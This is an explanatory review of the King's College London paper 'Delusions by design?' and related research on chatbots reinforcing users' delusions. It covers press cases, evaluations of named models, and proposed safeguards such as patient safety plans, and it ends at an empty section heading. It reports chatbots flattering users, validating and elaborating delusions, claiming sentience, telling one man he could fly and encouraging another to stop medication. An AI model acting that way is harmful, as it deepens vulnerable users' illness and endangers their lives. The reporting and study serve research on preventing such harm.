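# "Delusions by design?": the King's College London paper on chatbots and psychosis

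## The paper and the cases behind it

*Delusions by design?*, subtitled "How everyday AIs might be fuelling psychosis", is a paper about people whose delusions grew in conversation with chatbots such as ChatGPT. Twelve researchers wrote it, with Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist and doctoral fellow at King's College London, as first author and Thomas Pollak, also at King's, as last. They posted it in July 2025 on PsyArXiv, a website where psychologists share papers before peer review, and a revised version appeared in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2026. The researchers collect cases that journalists had reported, propose how a chatbot could strengthen a delusion, and recommend safeguards.

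A delusion is a fixed false belief that someone holds despite strong evidence against it and that others in the same culture do not share. Psychosis is a broader term for a loss of contact with reality, which may include delusions, hallucinations (such as hearing voices) and disordered thought, where one idea no longer follows from another. A person can have delusions without the other symptoms, which matters when deciding what to call these cases.

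The chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from enormous amounts of text. They write a reply by repeatedly predicting what comes next in the conversation. If a user writes that the neighbours are sending signals, the system cannot check whether this is true.

Morrin and a colleague had already seen patients whose chatbots validated their delusions when newspapers and magazines began to carry similar stories in April 2025. In the preprint's abstract, the team criticised psychiatrists interested in AI for concentrating on purpose-built therapy programs when people with mental illness would increasingly be using ordinary AI systems as a routine part of life. Most of the team's institutions are centres of psychiatry or psychology, in London, Durham and New York, but they also include a Lived Experience Advisory Board at King's, which brings people's own experience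 of mental illness into research.

The early coverage made stronger claims than the paper. The Independent's *ChatGPT is fuelling psychosis, doctors warn* opened with the claim that chatbots were pushing people towards psychosis. It also quoted Morrin, who called the problem a "genuine phenomenon" but complained that some commentary had "veered into moral panic territory", and Pollak, who said that psychiatric disorders "rarely appear out of nowhere". The paper's abstract left open whether a chatbot can bring on psychosis in someone with no existing vulnerability.

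### A prediction from 2023

Two years earlier, in August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard had suggested in an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots could set off delusions in people prone to psychosis. According to Dolan (2025) in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard thought the danger came partly from the strangeness of seeming to talk to someone while knowing it is a machine. He had no verified cases, so he invented examples. In one, a user believes that a foreign intelligence agency is spying through the chatbot. In another, a user believes they have worked out with ChatGPT how to save the planet from climate change.

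Østergaard then heard from users, relatives and journalists who described long chat sessions that had turned odd ideas into firm convictions. Monthly views of his editorial rose from about 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. He described this in a follow-up, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Chatbots and Delusions* (2025), subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". One of the examples he had invented closely resembles a case that Morrin's team collected, in which a user believed in a mission to rescue the planet from climate change through a "New Enlightenment" written jointly with a chatbot.

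The match is striking, but it supports Østergaard's claim that talking to chatbots can trigger or worsen psychosis less than it may seem to. People have worked radios, satellites and implanted chips into their delusions, so a psychiatrist could have expected chatbots to appear there too, whether or not they do any harm. In an interview for Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, Østergaard said he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but added that his personal opinion was "quite uninteresting" until someone tested it.

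### How the authors gathered their cases

Morrin's team used narrative synthesis: they read published accounts, looked for recurring patterns, and interpreted them using existing theories of psychosis. They did not examine any of the people they wrote about. *How popular AIs may be fueling psychosis* (Sapatkin, 2025) describes the version of the preprint last edited on 22 August 2025, for which the team went through news articles from April to June of that year and found 17 cases described in detail. The articles came from outlets such as *The New York Times*, *Rolling Stone* and the technology site Futurism.

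The number of "King's College cases" depends on the version cited. The *Lancet Psychiatry* article, *Artificial intelligence-associated delusions and large language models*, covers 20 cases. The most recent publication has the smallest figure, "n≈15". It is a conference abstract by Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues, also titled *Delusions by design?*, published in *European Psychiatry* in July 2026. The abstract also lists published case reports among its material, alongside media accounts and preliminary research. The preprint and the abstract describe the same pattern in the cases.

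### What people came to believe

One group of people believed that they were having a spiritual awakening, had a messianic mission, or had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. *Rolling Stone* reported a typical story in May 2025, which FlowingData (2025) excerpts. A teacher said her partner of seven years first used ChatGPT to organise his daily schedule. Within four or five weeks he trusted it over her. He cried as he read her its messages, which called him "spiral starchild" and "river walker".

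The hidden truth can also be secular. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it in May 2025 about simulation theory, the idea that the world is a digital copy under someone's control. His story opens The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). According to Dolan, ChatGPT told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", souls planted in false systems to wake others, and that he could fly if he believed it completely. He spent up to 16 hours a day talking to it before he realised something was wrong.

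Other people became convinced that the chatbot was conscious, or a god. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) quotes several such cases from the appendix to Morrin's paper. One user received the title "spark bearer" for bringing an AI persona named Lumina to life. Another thought he had built the first "truly recursive AI" and that it was giving him the answers to the universe.

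The remaining theme is love, and the appendix includes people who had fallen in love with a chatbot and believed it was their true partner. The authors had in mind users who take the program's imitation of affectionate talk as proof that it loves them back. Being fond of a chatbot, or lonely and comforted by one, is not a delusion.

These themes overlap. A person who thinks he has "awakened" an AI believes both that the machine is conscious and that he has a special role. Aarhus University retells a *Rolling Stone* report of a 35-year-old man with severe mental illness who believed he had contacted a sentient being, "Juliet", through ChatGPT. His belief turned into a grievance when he later concluded that the company behind the chatbot had taken her away from him, and what he did next had fatal consequences.

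The paper has no separate theme for grievance and persecution, but when Morrin spoke to the *Guardian* in 2026, he named three types of delusion: grandiose, romantic and paranoid. The two lists are compatible because his types are old psychiatric categories that could fit a patient from any century, while the paper's themes describe what people believed about chatbots in particular. Grandiose delusions, in which people greatly overrate their own importance or powers, include the messianic cases and many of those in which people thought they had woken a machine. Romantic delusions correspond to the paper's attachment theme.

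The paranoid type covers material that is scattered across the paper's themes. When Tong and colleagues re-sorted the appendix, they added a fourth heading for it, "persecutory and conspiratorial delusions". Under it they put a user who wanted revenge, to whom a chatbot wrote "You should be angry", and others whom chatbots told that the FBI was targeting them. Torres could also go here, because ChatGPT told him that the world had been built "to contain you" (*Times*, quoted in Longreads, 2025), which is as much a persecutory idea as a revelation. There are so few cases, and most fit more than one label, that the number under each heading means little.

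### Why "AI-associated delusions"

The press was already calling the phenomenon "AI psychosis" or "ChatGPT psychosis". The preprint uses "psychosis" in its title, but its abstract puts "so-called" before the popular labels. The version in *The Lancet Psychiatry* replaced "psychosis" in the title with "artificial intelligence-associated delusions".

In August 2025, Morrin had told Pharmaceutical Technology that "AI psychosis" might be a misnomer, because the reports gave evidence only of delusions and of none of the other hallmarks of a psychotic disorder. He said in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that his team had found no hallucinations or disordered thought of the sort that would suggest a chronic illness such as schizophrenia. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026), a later study that Morrin and Pollak co-wrote, gives the fullest defence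 of the new term, on the grounds that "AI psychosis" "overstates the clinical picture". "Delusions" confines the name to the symptom that the reports describe, and "associated" leaves open whether the chatbot caused it, worsened it or was merely there.

Other researchers have not settled on the same words:

- Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, keep "AI psychosis" but say that they use it only as a descriptive label and are not proposing a new diagnosis.
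- Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025), in *The Psychogenic Machine*, keep it too, and define it so widely that it covers any adverse psychiatric symptom that begins or worsens after intense or prolonged use of generative AI. They concede that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise.
- Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis", and add that "induced" is not meant to assert a cause.

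The last of these is a real disagreement, because Tong and colleagues worked largely from the cases in Morrin's appendix and reached a different conclusion. They agree that hallucinations are uncommon, but they see delusions too bizarre to be possible, drastic changes in behaviour, and perhaps the social withdrawal and loss of motivation that psychiatrists call negative symptoms. They think this looks more like schizophrenia than like delusional disorder, in which people hold a false but plausible belief and otherwise function fairly well.

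Morrin's term seems the better one for now. "Induced" asserts a cause in ordinary English, and a reader who meets the phrase in a headline will never see the disclaimer. The clinical observation behind his choice is shakier. That news stories mention only delusions is weak evidence that the people in them had no other symptoms, because journalists do not carry out psychiatric examinations. A reporter would probably mention it if someone had heard voices, but could easily miss disordered thought or not know to ask about it. People whose thinking is badly disorganised are also less likely to give a coherent interview or to have a chat history that makes a good story. Morrin himself qualified the point as holding "from what was reported anecdotally".

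### The limits of press cases

The same difficulty affects nearly everything a reader would want to know about the people in the sample. Au Yeung and colleagues, who summarise the 17 cases, caution that the cases are not clinically validated. A news report can repeat a doctor's diagnosis if the family shares it, but it cannot establish one, nor can it rule out bipolar disorder, drug use or weeks of lost sleep, each of which can produce a similar episode.

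The case reports are particularly weak on psychiatric history, and much depends on whether these people were already vulnerable. The *Times* reports that Torres had no history of mental illness that might explain a break with reality. But Dolan says ChatGPT encouraged him to stop taking his medication, so he was evidently taking some. Both statements can be true, but a psychiatrist would want to know what the medication was for, how long he had taken it and whether any relatives had been ill. According to Sapatkin, Morrin's team concede that nobody can currently tell which of the reported individuals had earlier risk factors.

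The cases also come without a count of how many people used chatbots in similar ways. "Delusions by design?" cites 5.24 billion visits to ChatGPT in May 2025 alone. Some of those visitors must have talked to it for hours every day about God, love or the nature of reality and stayed well, and no newspaper ran a story about them. Seventeen or twenty cases therefore give no idea of how risky such use is. The cases also came from a very short period, which overlapped with an update to ChatGPT's underlying model that critics found "overly sycophantic", meaning too ready to flatter and agree. The sample may partly reflect how that one product behaved during that period.

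One advantage of press reports is that many quote the chatbot's messages word for word. Ordinary psychiatric case histories have nothing comparable, because a friend or preacher who encouraged a patient's delusion rarely leaves a transcript. The press reports are therefore fairly good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, even though journalists chose the excerpts, but poor evidence of the state of the person reading it. The chatbots' messages matter more for this paper, because its main proposal concerns how a chatbot responds to a delusion.

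Østergaard wants clinicians to supply the missing case reports, written by professionals who have examined the patient. Meanwhile, the press cases are already influencing how researchers test chatbots. Au Yeung and colleagues wrote 16 test conversations around the three themes, and Nicholls and colleagues gave their fictional user a belief in simulated reality because it resembled the reported cases. If journalists chose an unrepresentative set of delusions in the spring of 2025, these tests have the same bias.

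## How a chatbot could amplify a delusion

Morrin's team propose a loop that starts with ordinary use. People ask a chatbot for help with a task, find the answers good and come to trust it. Later they bring it something personal or philosophical. The chatbot agrees with the idea and adds to it, and their next message starts from the enlarged version. As this repeats, they spend more time in the conversation and rely on the chatbot to interpret events for them. They begin to find doctors, relatives and friends who doubt the idea less believable than the chatbot. That weakens reality testing, which means checking a belief against evidence or other people's judgement. Nicholls and colleagues, who describe this sequence in the introduction to their own experiment, note that its pace and order vary considerably.

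The case of Eugene Torres, the Manhattan accountant, fits this pattern well. He first used ChatGPT for office tasks, then asked it about simulation theory, a respectable topic in philosophy. Its replies moved from the theory to Torres himself and gave him a special role. His long days with ChatGPT left little time for anyone who might have disagreed. At one point it told him that he would not fall from the top of a 19-storey building if he truly believed he could fly. The loop can also break, because Torres came to doubt what he was reading.

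This case's fit with the loop is weak evidence for it, because Morrin's team built the loop from press cases like this one. The illness could also have driven the conversation. A man who was already becoming unwell might ask whether the world is real, stop sleeping and type all day, and the chatbot's replies would then reflect his illness. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence from outside the press cases.

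### What each part adds

A sycophantic chatbot agrees with its users and flatters them. Morrin told Scientific American that this creates "a sort of echo chamber for one". *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces sycophancy to training. Companies ask people to rate sample replies, then adjust the model to produce more of the kind they rate highly. People like to hear that they are right, so they give higher ratings to replies that agree with them, and this can make a chatbot flattering even if nobody intended it.

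Memory lets the agreement build up. A language model writes each reply from the text in its context window, the stretch of conversation it can process at once. According to Nicholls and colleagues, the original ChatGPT's window held about 3,000 words, so the start of a long conversation soon dropped out. Some newer models can process more than a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and several also carry personal details from one conversation to the next. Models adapt to patterns in the window, so if it contains weeks of talk about glitches in reality, the model is likely to produce more of the same.

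Users tend to see intention in a chatbot's replies. People respond socially to machines with even slight human traits, and *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) links delusions to "overmentalizing", an exaggerated tendency to attribute intentions to others. A person who does this may read a fluent reply as the considered view of someone who knows them. The direct evidence is thin, though. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which people's beliefs on general-knowledge questions shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent, but less if they thought it was conscious.

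Disordered language is also a concern. A chatbot usually treats whatever a user types as meaningful and tries to continue it helpfully, which helps when the user makes typing errors but is bad when the user is psychotic. Nicholls and colleagues sent five models a message in the loose, disconnected style of psychotic thought disorder, with no earlier conversation. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast answered in the same style ("Thursdays leak because they're watercolor gods"). Only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 treated the incoherence itself as a warning sign. Dohnány and colleagues suspect that such language is too unlike the training data for safety training to work reliably on it. This probably matters most for people who already have a psychotic illness, since Morrin found no disordered thought in the press cases.

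### "Agential" AI and the shared delusion

In the preprint's abstract, Morrin and colleagues describe people having "agential interactions with AI systems". The phrase suggests that users treat the AI as a responsive partner that seems to act on goals. Morrin has said that this separates AI from earlier technology. The contrast holds for responsiveness, since a chatbot's reply depends on what the user has just typed, whereas a radio broadcast stays the same even if a listener thinks it is about him.

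But the loop only requires the chatbot to be responsive, and a program can agree with an idea and extend it without wanting anything. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin state that their descriptions of chatbot behaviour refer to patterns of output and do not imply "intentionality, agency, or internal states". They prefer to describe the chatbot as playing a role, usually that of a polite assistant, which a user can coax it to exchange for another. "Agential" is therefore best read as describing how the exchange feels to the user. "Responsive" would still be a better word for a psychiatric paper, because many of the people in the cases believed that the chatbot really had intentions.

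A similar caution applies to *folie à deux*, the old psychiatric name for a delusion shared by two people. Classically, a dominant partner passes on an already formed belief. Augustin and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on and cannot share in a psychosis, so they use the comparison only as a metaphor. They think it captures how two parties can drift away from reality when neither pushes back.

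Dohnány and colleagues use the phrase in their title but qualify it in much the same way, saying that "belief" is shorthand for a role the chatbot plays. Their own term is "bidirectional belief amplification". The chatbot's validation strengthens the user's belief, the user types the stronger belief back into the conversation, and that text shapes the next reply. To demonstrate this, they had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini discuss a worrying event at work for ten turns. One copy played a user with some degree of paranoia, and the other played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from paranoia-reinforcing to inquisitive. Across 300 such conversations, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other.

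This is good evidence about language models, but it shows little about people because the "user" was also a language model and adapted to its input in the same way. A frightened person may react quite differently.

### A three-part refinement

Augustin and colleagues look more closely at the chatbot's side and separate three things that "sycophancy" often covers:

- *Linguistic alignment* is copying the form of the user's language, such as vocabulary and sentence structure. It can happen without any agreement.
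- *Hyperpersonalized generation* is producing new content out of the user's own ideas and history.
- *Sycophancy*, in their narrower sense, is validating a belief and never challenging it.

They call the combination an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one.

"Delusions by design?" describes a man who asked ChatGPT to search a Chinese food receipt for hidden messages. ChatGPT was sycophantic, praising his eye and agreeing that the receipt needed analysis. It then reportedly found references to his mother, his ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil. This went beyond agreeing with him, because it worked details of his life into the delusion.

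The evidence for the three parts is uneven. Researchers have found that language models adjust the length and style of their replies to match the other speaker, but nobody has shown that closer matching makes a delusion more likely. There is more evidence for the role of sycophancy, including preliminary evidence that it makes people more certain of what they already believe. The authors acknowledge that the idea of the three working together is a hypothesis, and that the spiral does not explain why only a minority of users are affected.

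### What real conversations show

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on users' chat logs instead of press reports. The logs contain 391,562 messages, supplied by 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or by their families. Most of the messages were exchanged with GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. Many participants came from a support group, and some had already appeared in news stories. The team defined 28 behaviours and used another AI model to label every message.

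They found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages (more than 80%, according to their introduction). In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations went on about twice as long after either side sent a romantic message. One participant began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

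The 70% figure is weaker evidence against the chatbot than it seems. The team's definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which accounts for 36.3% of chatbot messages. Good listeners do this too. The study had no comparison group of people who chatted at similar length and stayed well, so the figure may be ordinary for GPT-4o. The labels also matched the human majority only about 78% of the time in a checked sample. A romantic message may come before a long conversation simply because people in love keep talking.

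Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used nearly the same transcripts to ask which side was influencing the other. They labelled each message as endorsing a delusion or not, and then fitted a statistical model to the sequence. For a user's message it has this form:

log-odds of a delusional message = baseline + (β₁ × influence of the chatbot's earlier messages) + (β₂ × influence of the user's own earlier messages)

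Log-odds express probability in a form that lets separate influences add up. Each delusional message raises its influence term, the increase then fades at a steady rate, and β measures how strongly the accumulated increases count. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages, for four pathways in total.

| Pathway | Strength (β) | Turns until half the influence is gone | Average accumulated influence (log-odds) |
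|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to self | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to self | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

When the team removed the path from chatbot to user, the model fitted the data significantly worse. This favours a two-way loop over the view that chatbots merely echo a delusion that would have grown anyway. Users produced sharp jumps that faded quickly, while the chatbot's consistency with its own earlier messages was the main factor that kept a delusion going. That effect averaged 1.09 log-odds, which is roughly a tripling of the odds. If that is right, the usual complaint about flattery is incomplete, because a chatbot that has once endorsed a delusion tends to continue from its own earlier messages.

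The result is only predictive. If one thing regularly comes before another and helps forecast it, the first may cause the second, or both may depend on something nobody measured. For example, a manic episode that worsens over a week could shape what the user types and, through that, what the chatbot writes back. The labels also record what people wrote, which is only a rough guide to how firmly they believed it. Mehta and colleagues say that an experiment that deliberately drew people into delusions would settle the matter but would be unethical.

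### Testing the models

Researchers can experiment on the chatbots instead, most simply by sending them single messages. In a 2026 study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, Elaine Shen and colleagues compared replies to 79 psychotic prompts with replies to 79 control prompts. Augustin and colleagues report that clinicians judged replies to psychotic content inappropriate or only partly appropriate. But single messages leave out the long conversation that the loop depends on.

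Nicholls and colleagues tested how conversation history affects chatbots' replies to a user with delusions. One of the researchers played "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a simulation, in a 116-turn conversation with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5. By the end, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima" and was claiming to be conscious. The team then gave this conversation to five models as if it were their own, followed by test messages, such as one about Lee's plan to stop his psychiatric medication. They repeated most of the messages with only the first 50 turns and with no history. Human raters scored the replies from 0 to 3 for risk, such as accepting the delusion or adding to it, and for safety, such as challenging it or directing Lee to help.

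| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risky from the start; no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 by turn 50, then levelled off |

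The conversation that drew GPT-4o into the delusion also gave the two safer models more signs that Lee was ill. Both often admitted fault for the earlier messages before changing course. They still made mistakes. Given the full history, Claude once tried to talk Lee out of recruiting followers but also told him that "The ledger is real", meaning the log of evidence for the simulation.

The models also failed in different ways. GPT-4o advised Lee to consult his prescriber about the medication, but agreed that the pills dulled his perception of the simulation and offered to log what he perceived without them. Gemini urged him to keep taking them so he could continue cataloguing glitches. Gemini's advice was safer than its reasoning, because a user who accepts the reasoning may later draw a different conclusion from it.

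Acceptance of the delusional premise rose and fell with risk, but praise of the user, which is how this team defined sycophancy, did not. This is consistent with Augustin and colleagues' view that flattery and elaboration are separate problems. A developer could therefore remove the compliments from a chatbot without removing the danger.

These results all come from one role-played transcript with one kind of delusion. The team collected a single reply for nearly every combination of model, history and message, and one rater alone scored 135 of the 195 replies. They generated five more replies for two of the combinations and got largely consistent results. The GPT-4o they tested was the original May 2024 version, which was less flattering than the update ChatGPT users received in the spring of 2025.

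Companies have since replaced the models in that experiment. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) tested a later set in August 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20, and newer models have been released since. They replayed 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 people and had each model write the next reply at every point. Every model showed less delusional behaviour than the original chatbots had, but that comparison overstates the improvement, because the team had picked the stretches for their harmful replies. GPT-4o scored 50.3% on the replay, compared with 86.2% in the original transcripts. It is fairer to compare GPT-5.4's 15.6% with GPT-4o's replay score, and the improvement is still large. Not all the other companies' models did as well, and Grok 4.20 scored about 70%.

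GPT-5.4 showed more delusional behaviour as the researchers added more of the preceding conversation, whereas GPT-5.2 had become safer with more history in the earlier experiment. When the researchers put 350 extra messages in front of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The two results may be compatible. Some history helps a model recognise that a person is in trouble, and Lee's decline was obvious, but hundreds of messages from a real, messier conversation may weaken the safeguards. Neither team tested this explanation.

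### How far "by design" holds up

The preprint's title asks whether these are delusions "by design". There is now strong evidence that the way companies build chatbots affects how much they reinforce a delusion, but nothing in the tests suggests that this reinforcement is intentional. Five models responded very differently to the same words from Lee. OpenAI's early GPT-5 had helped to write Lee's delusion in September 2025, and by December the company's GPT-5.2 had the lowest risk score of the five. Nicholls and colleagues call such reinforcement a "preventable alignment failure", meaning a failure to make the model behave as it should, and on this evidence they are right that developers can greatly reduce it.

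The title's other word, "delusions", is harder to support. Lee was not a real person, and the people whose transcripts *DelusionEval* replayed never read the new replies. These experiments measure what a chatbot writes to someone with a delusion, but they cannot show whether different replies would have helped that person recover or prevented the illness. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin make the same point about the real cases, none of which has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

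## The safeguards the paper proposes

Morrin's team expect AI to spread through everyday life whatever psychiatrists advise, so they ask how someone with a psychotic illness could use chatbots more safely instead of telling patients to avoid them. Kumari and Otermans (2026), in *Chatbot psychosis*, an editorial in the *British Journal of Psychiatry*, defend the same starting point as harm reduction, the principle behind needle exchanges. They argue that restriction or alarm would be neither effective nor proportionate when chatbots are already so common. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, also call their approach harm reduction, but they want clinicians to set structured limits on use. Both approaches could suit the same patient at different times, because someone in remission can plan how to use a chatbot, but after three nights of typing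 that person mainly needs to stop and sleep.

The team also see a possible benefit for people with schizophrenia, who tend to hear a limited number of distinct voices. Some spend hours rehearsing arguments with a persecutor. According to Sapatkin, the team suggest that a "socially responsive, predictably nonthreatening" AI could draw a patient's attention away from those voices, because the patient would spend some of that time thinking about the next exchange with the AI.

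This is a hypothesis, and it concerns a different group from the press cases, in which Morrin found no hallucinations. It is also in tension with a concern Morrin and colleagues raise in their conference abstract, that people with psychosis are especially prone to see intention in a chatbot. The humanlike quality that might let a chatbot compete with a hostile voice could also make it another voice to worry about. A chatbot is also not very predictable when its maker replaces the underlying model every few months.

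### The four tools

The team want the AI to act as an "epistemic ally", meaning a partner that helps a patient keep track of what is real, as well as a therapist or friend. The preprint's abstract lists four tools for this:

- A *personalised instruction protocol* is a standing set of instructions that the patient writes, ideally with a clinician. The chatbot would receive it before every conversation, as it does the developer's own hidden instructions (the "system prompt").
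- A *digital advance statement* records what the patient, while well, wants the AI to do if signs of relapse appear. It supplies the consent, and the protocol supplies the text the model works from. One document could do both.
- *Reflective check-ins* are, as the name suggests, pauses in which the AI asks the patient to step back from the conversation and take stock.
- *Escalation safeguards* bring in a human being when a conversation looks dangerous. Developers would have to build these, and someone would have to be available to respond.

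Patients and clinical teams would write a "digital safety plan" together, as many already do for relapse prevention.

Nadia, an invented patient, has been well for a year. During her last episode she believed that number plates carried coded messages for her. She and her nurse write a page for the chatbot she uses for recipes and job applications. It lists the number plates as a past theme, and sleeping less than four hours and ignoring her brother's calls as early warning signs. She gives the chatbot permission to point these out gently and to suggest ringing the nurse. She also writes a message to her later self: "You have felt this certain before, and it passed. Ring Karen first."

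Eight months later, at three in the morning, Nadia asks the chatbot to find the pattern in forty number plates. Without the plan, a helpful chatbot would treat this as an ordinary puzzle and look for a pattern, much as ChatGPT did with the Chinese food receipt. The plan gives it a reason to decline, show Nadia her own message and ask how she has been sleeping.

Psychiatry has a precedent for this in the advance choice document, in which patients say, while they are well, how they want to be treated in a crisis. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Digital Advance Choice Documents* (2023) is a plan to introduce an electronic version in clinics. It describes demand as high but delivery as limited, which is a bad sign for a proposal that would give the same clinics another document to write. It also covers the law and what should happen if clinicians do not follow a patient's choice,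 whereas a page of instructions to a chatbot has no such legal framework.

In *We Build Around It*, a response to the *Lancet Psychiatry* article, valethrum reports that members of valethrum's community of people with AI companions already write safety plans without waiting for a clinic. The plans include escalation routes and permission for the AI to refuse the user. The piece is advocacy, and partly presents the views of the AI companions. It offers no evidence that the plans prevent harm, but it suggests that some users would be willing to write one.

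### Clinicians, families and developers

The team's advice to clinicians is easier to carry out because it requires no new software. They want clinicians to routinely ask patients how much they use AI and what they use it for, and to learn enough about language models to understand the answers. They also want mental health services to prepare material for patients and families on the risks and benefits of using AI during recovery. Pollak told Time that these questions belong in relapse prevention for anyone with a history of psychosis, but such conversations were still rare.

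Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest asking more specific questions about how human the patient takes the chatbot to be, how far the patient trusts it, and whether long sessions coincide with insomnia, intoxication or stress. They also suggest reading parts of the chat with the patient, which seems especially useful because a patient's summary may leave out what the chatbot added.

In Scientific American, Morrin recommended that families take a non-judgemental approach, neither attacking the belief nor endorsing it, because a direct challenge can make the person defensive. Relatives can also encourage breaks from the chatbot. The warning signs in Time's article include withdrawal, changes in mood or sleep, and excessive time with any AI system.

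The developers' list owes much to Ziv Ben-Zion, whose one-page comment in *Nature*, *Why we need mandatory safeguards for emotionally responsive AI* (2025), appeared eight days before the preprint. Morrin summarised its four proposals for Pharmaceutical Technology:

- Chatbots should keep reminding users that they are not human.
- They should flag language that suggests psychological distress.
- They should keep to conversational limits, such as no emotional intimacy and no discussion of suicide.
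- Companies should involve clinicians, ethicists and specialists in human–AI interaction in auditing their systems.

Morrin's team also proposed clear rules for acceptable use, limits on the personal information users can share, and tools for reporting problems, with a prompt response from the company.

Morrin has since questioned the strict version of the conversational limits. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026), he and four co-authors, including Pollak and Østergaard, compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation gets difficult. Research on psychotherapy and crisis lines links sudden endings to worse outcomes, although the co-authors acknowledge that this does not prove any particular chatbot rule harmful. valethrum describes a related problem with gentler interruptions. A lonely user may take a sudden suggestion to go and eat something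 as rejection and apologise for talking too much. The chatbot may then reassure them so heavily that the interruption deepens their attachment.

### Where the plan could fail

All four tools work better if the software can detect a patient's relapse. Kumari and Otermans wrote in February 2026 that chatbots could not detect an escalating psychotic episode during a long interaction. That now seems too strong, since two of the models Nicholls and colleagues tested did detect Lee's decline, although it was obvious. Morrin and his co-authors doubt that anyone can reliably infer a person's mental state from a transcript, because people in very different states can write similar sentences and some of the highest-risk patients say the least. A chatbot with Nadia's plan would have a record of her asking about number plates at three in the morning, but not of whether she had stopped eating or was up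 with a new baby.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) points out that even a highly accurate test for a rare condition may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that one user in 10,000 is becoming psychotic, and that a detector catches 90% of these users but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it flags 90 people correctly and 9,999 wrongly. If the same detector monitors only 1,000 patients with a history of psychosis, 100 of whom are relapsing, it flags 90 correctly and 9 wrongly.

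This is a good argument for personal plans over a filter for everybody. The real figures would probably be worse, because patients in remission have ordinary reasons to talk about their old delusions, and those conversations could set off false alarms.

*The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) makes a more general objection. A language model learns from patterns across a population, so a reply that suits most people may be dangerous for a psychiatric patient who interprets it in an unusual way. The paper argues that neither carefully worded instructions nor further training can remove this risk, and proposes introducing chatbots into psychiatry in stages that clinicians can reverse. The objection is weaker against a plan like Nadia's, which describes to the model how she differs from other users. But her plan covers only the ways she has been ill before, and her next delusion may be unrelated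 to number plates.

Nadia could also delete the plan. James MacCabe, who co-wrote the preprint, told Time that people with delusions "think it's reality", so she may see the plan as a mistake just when she needs it. Locking the plan would take away her right to change her mind while she is well, and she could still use another company's chatbot. Delaying the deletion and notifying her nurse might be a tolerable compromise.

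Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own earlier messages did the most to sustain a delusion, so a chatbot that has already endorsed one is a poor choice to monitor itself. Researchers quoted in Maastricht University's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* propose a separate "Good Samaritan AI" that would follow the conversation and step in with warnings or sources of support. It might still miss a relapse, but it would not be influenced by earlier messages of its own endorsing the delusion.

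Any such system needs sensitive data, such as a list of someone's past delusions, but Morrin's team also want to limit what users share. For research that links chat transcripts to health records, Morrin and his co-authors recommend collecting as little data as possible, anonymising it and strictly controlling access. A safety plan that has to reach Nadia's nurse, however, cannot be fully anonymous.

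It is also unclear whether consent given in health still holds in illness. If Nadia types that she is perfectly well and withdraws her permission, she may be relapsing or she may just like puzzles. A clinician could assess whether she was able to make that decision, but a chatbot has only the text. The team's wording helps because the permission is for the AI "to gently intervene". Showing Nadia her own message would do her little harm if she is well, so her earlier consent seems enough. Alerting her brother could embarrass her or damage her trust in him, so it should require much better evidence.

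Kumari and Otermans accept that no design can fully prevent harm, and they warn against relying solely on automated detection or on users' own reports. They favour several layers of protection and place more responsibility on developers than on users, because developers control the design. On that view, the four tools could be worth having even if each one often fails, as long as nobody treats them as a substitute for a clinician.

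### What OpenAI has built

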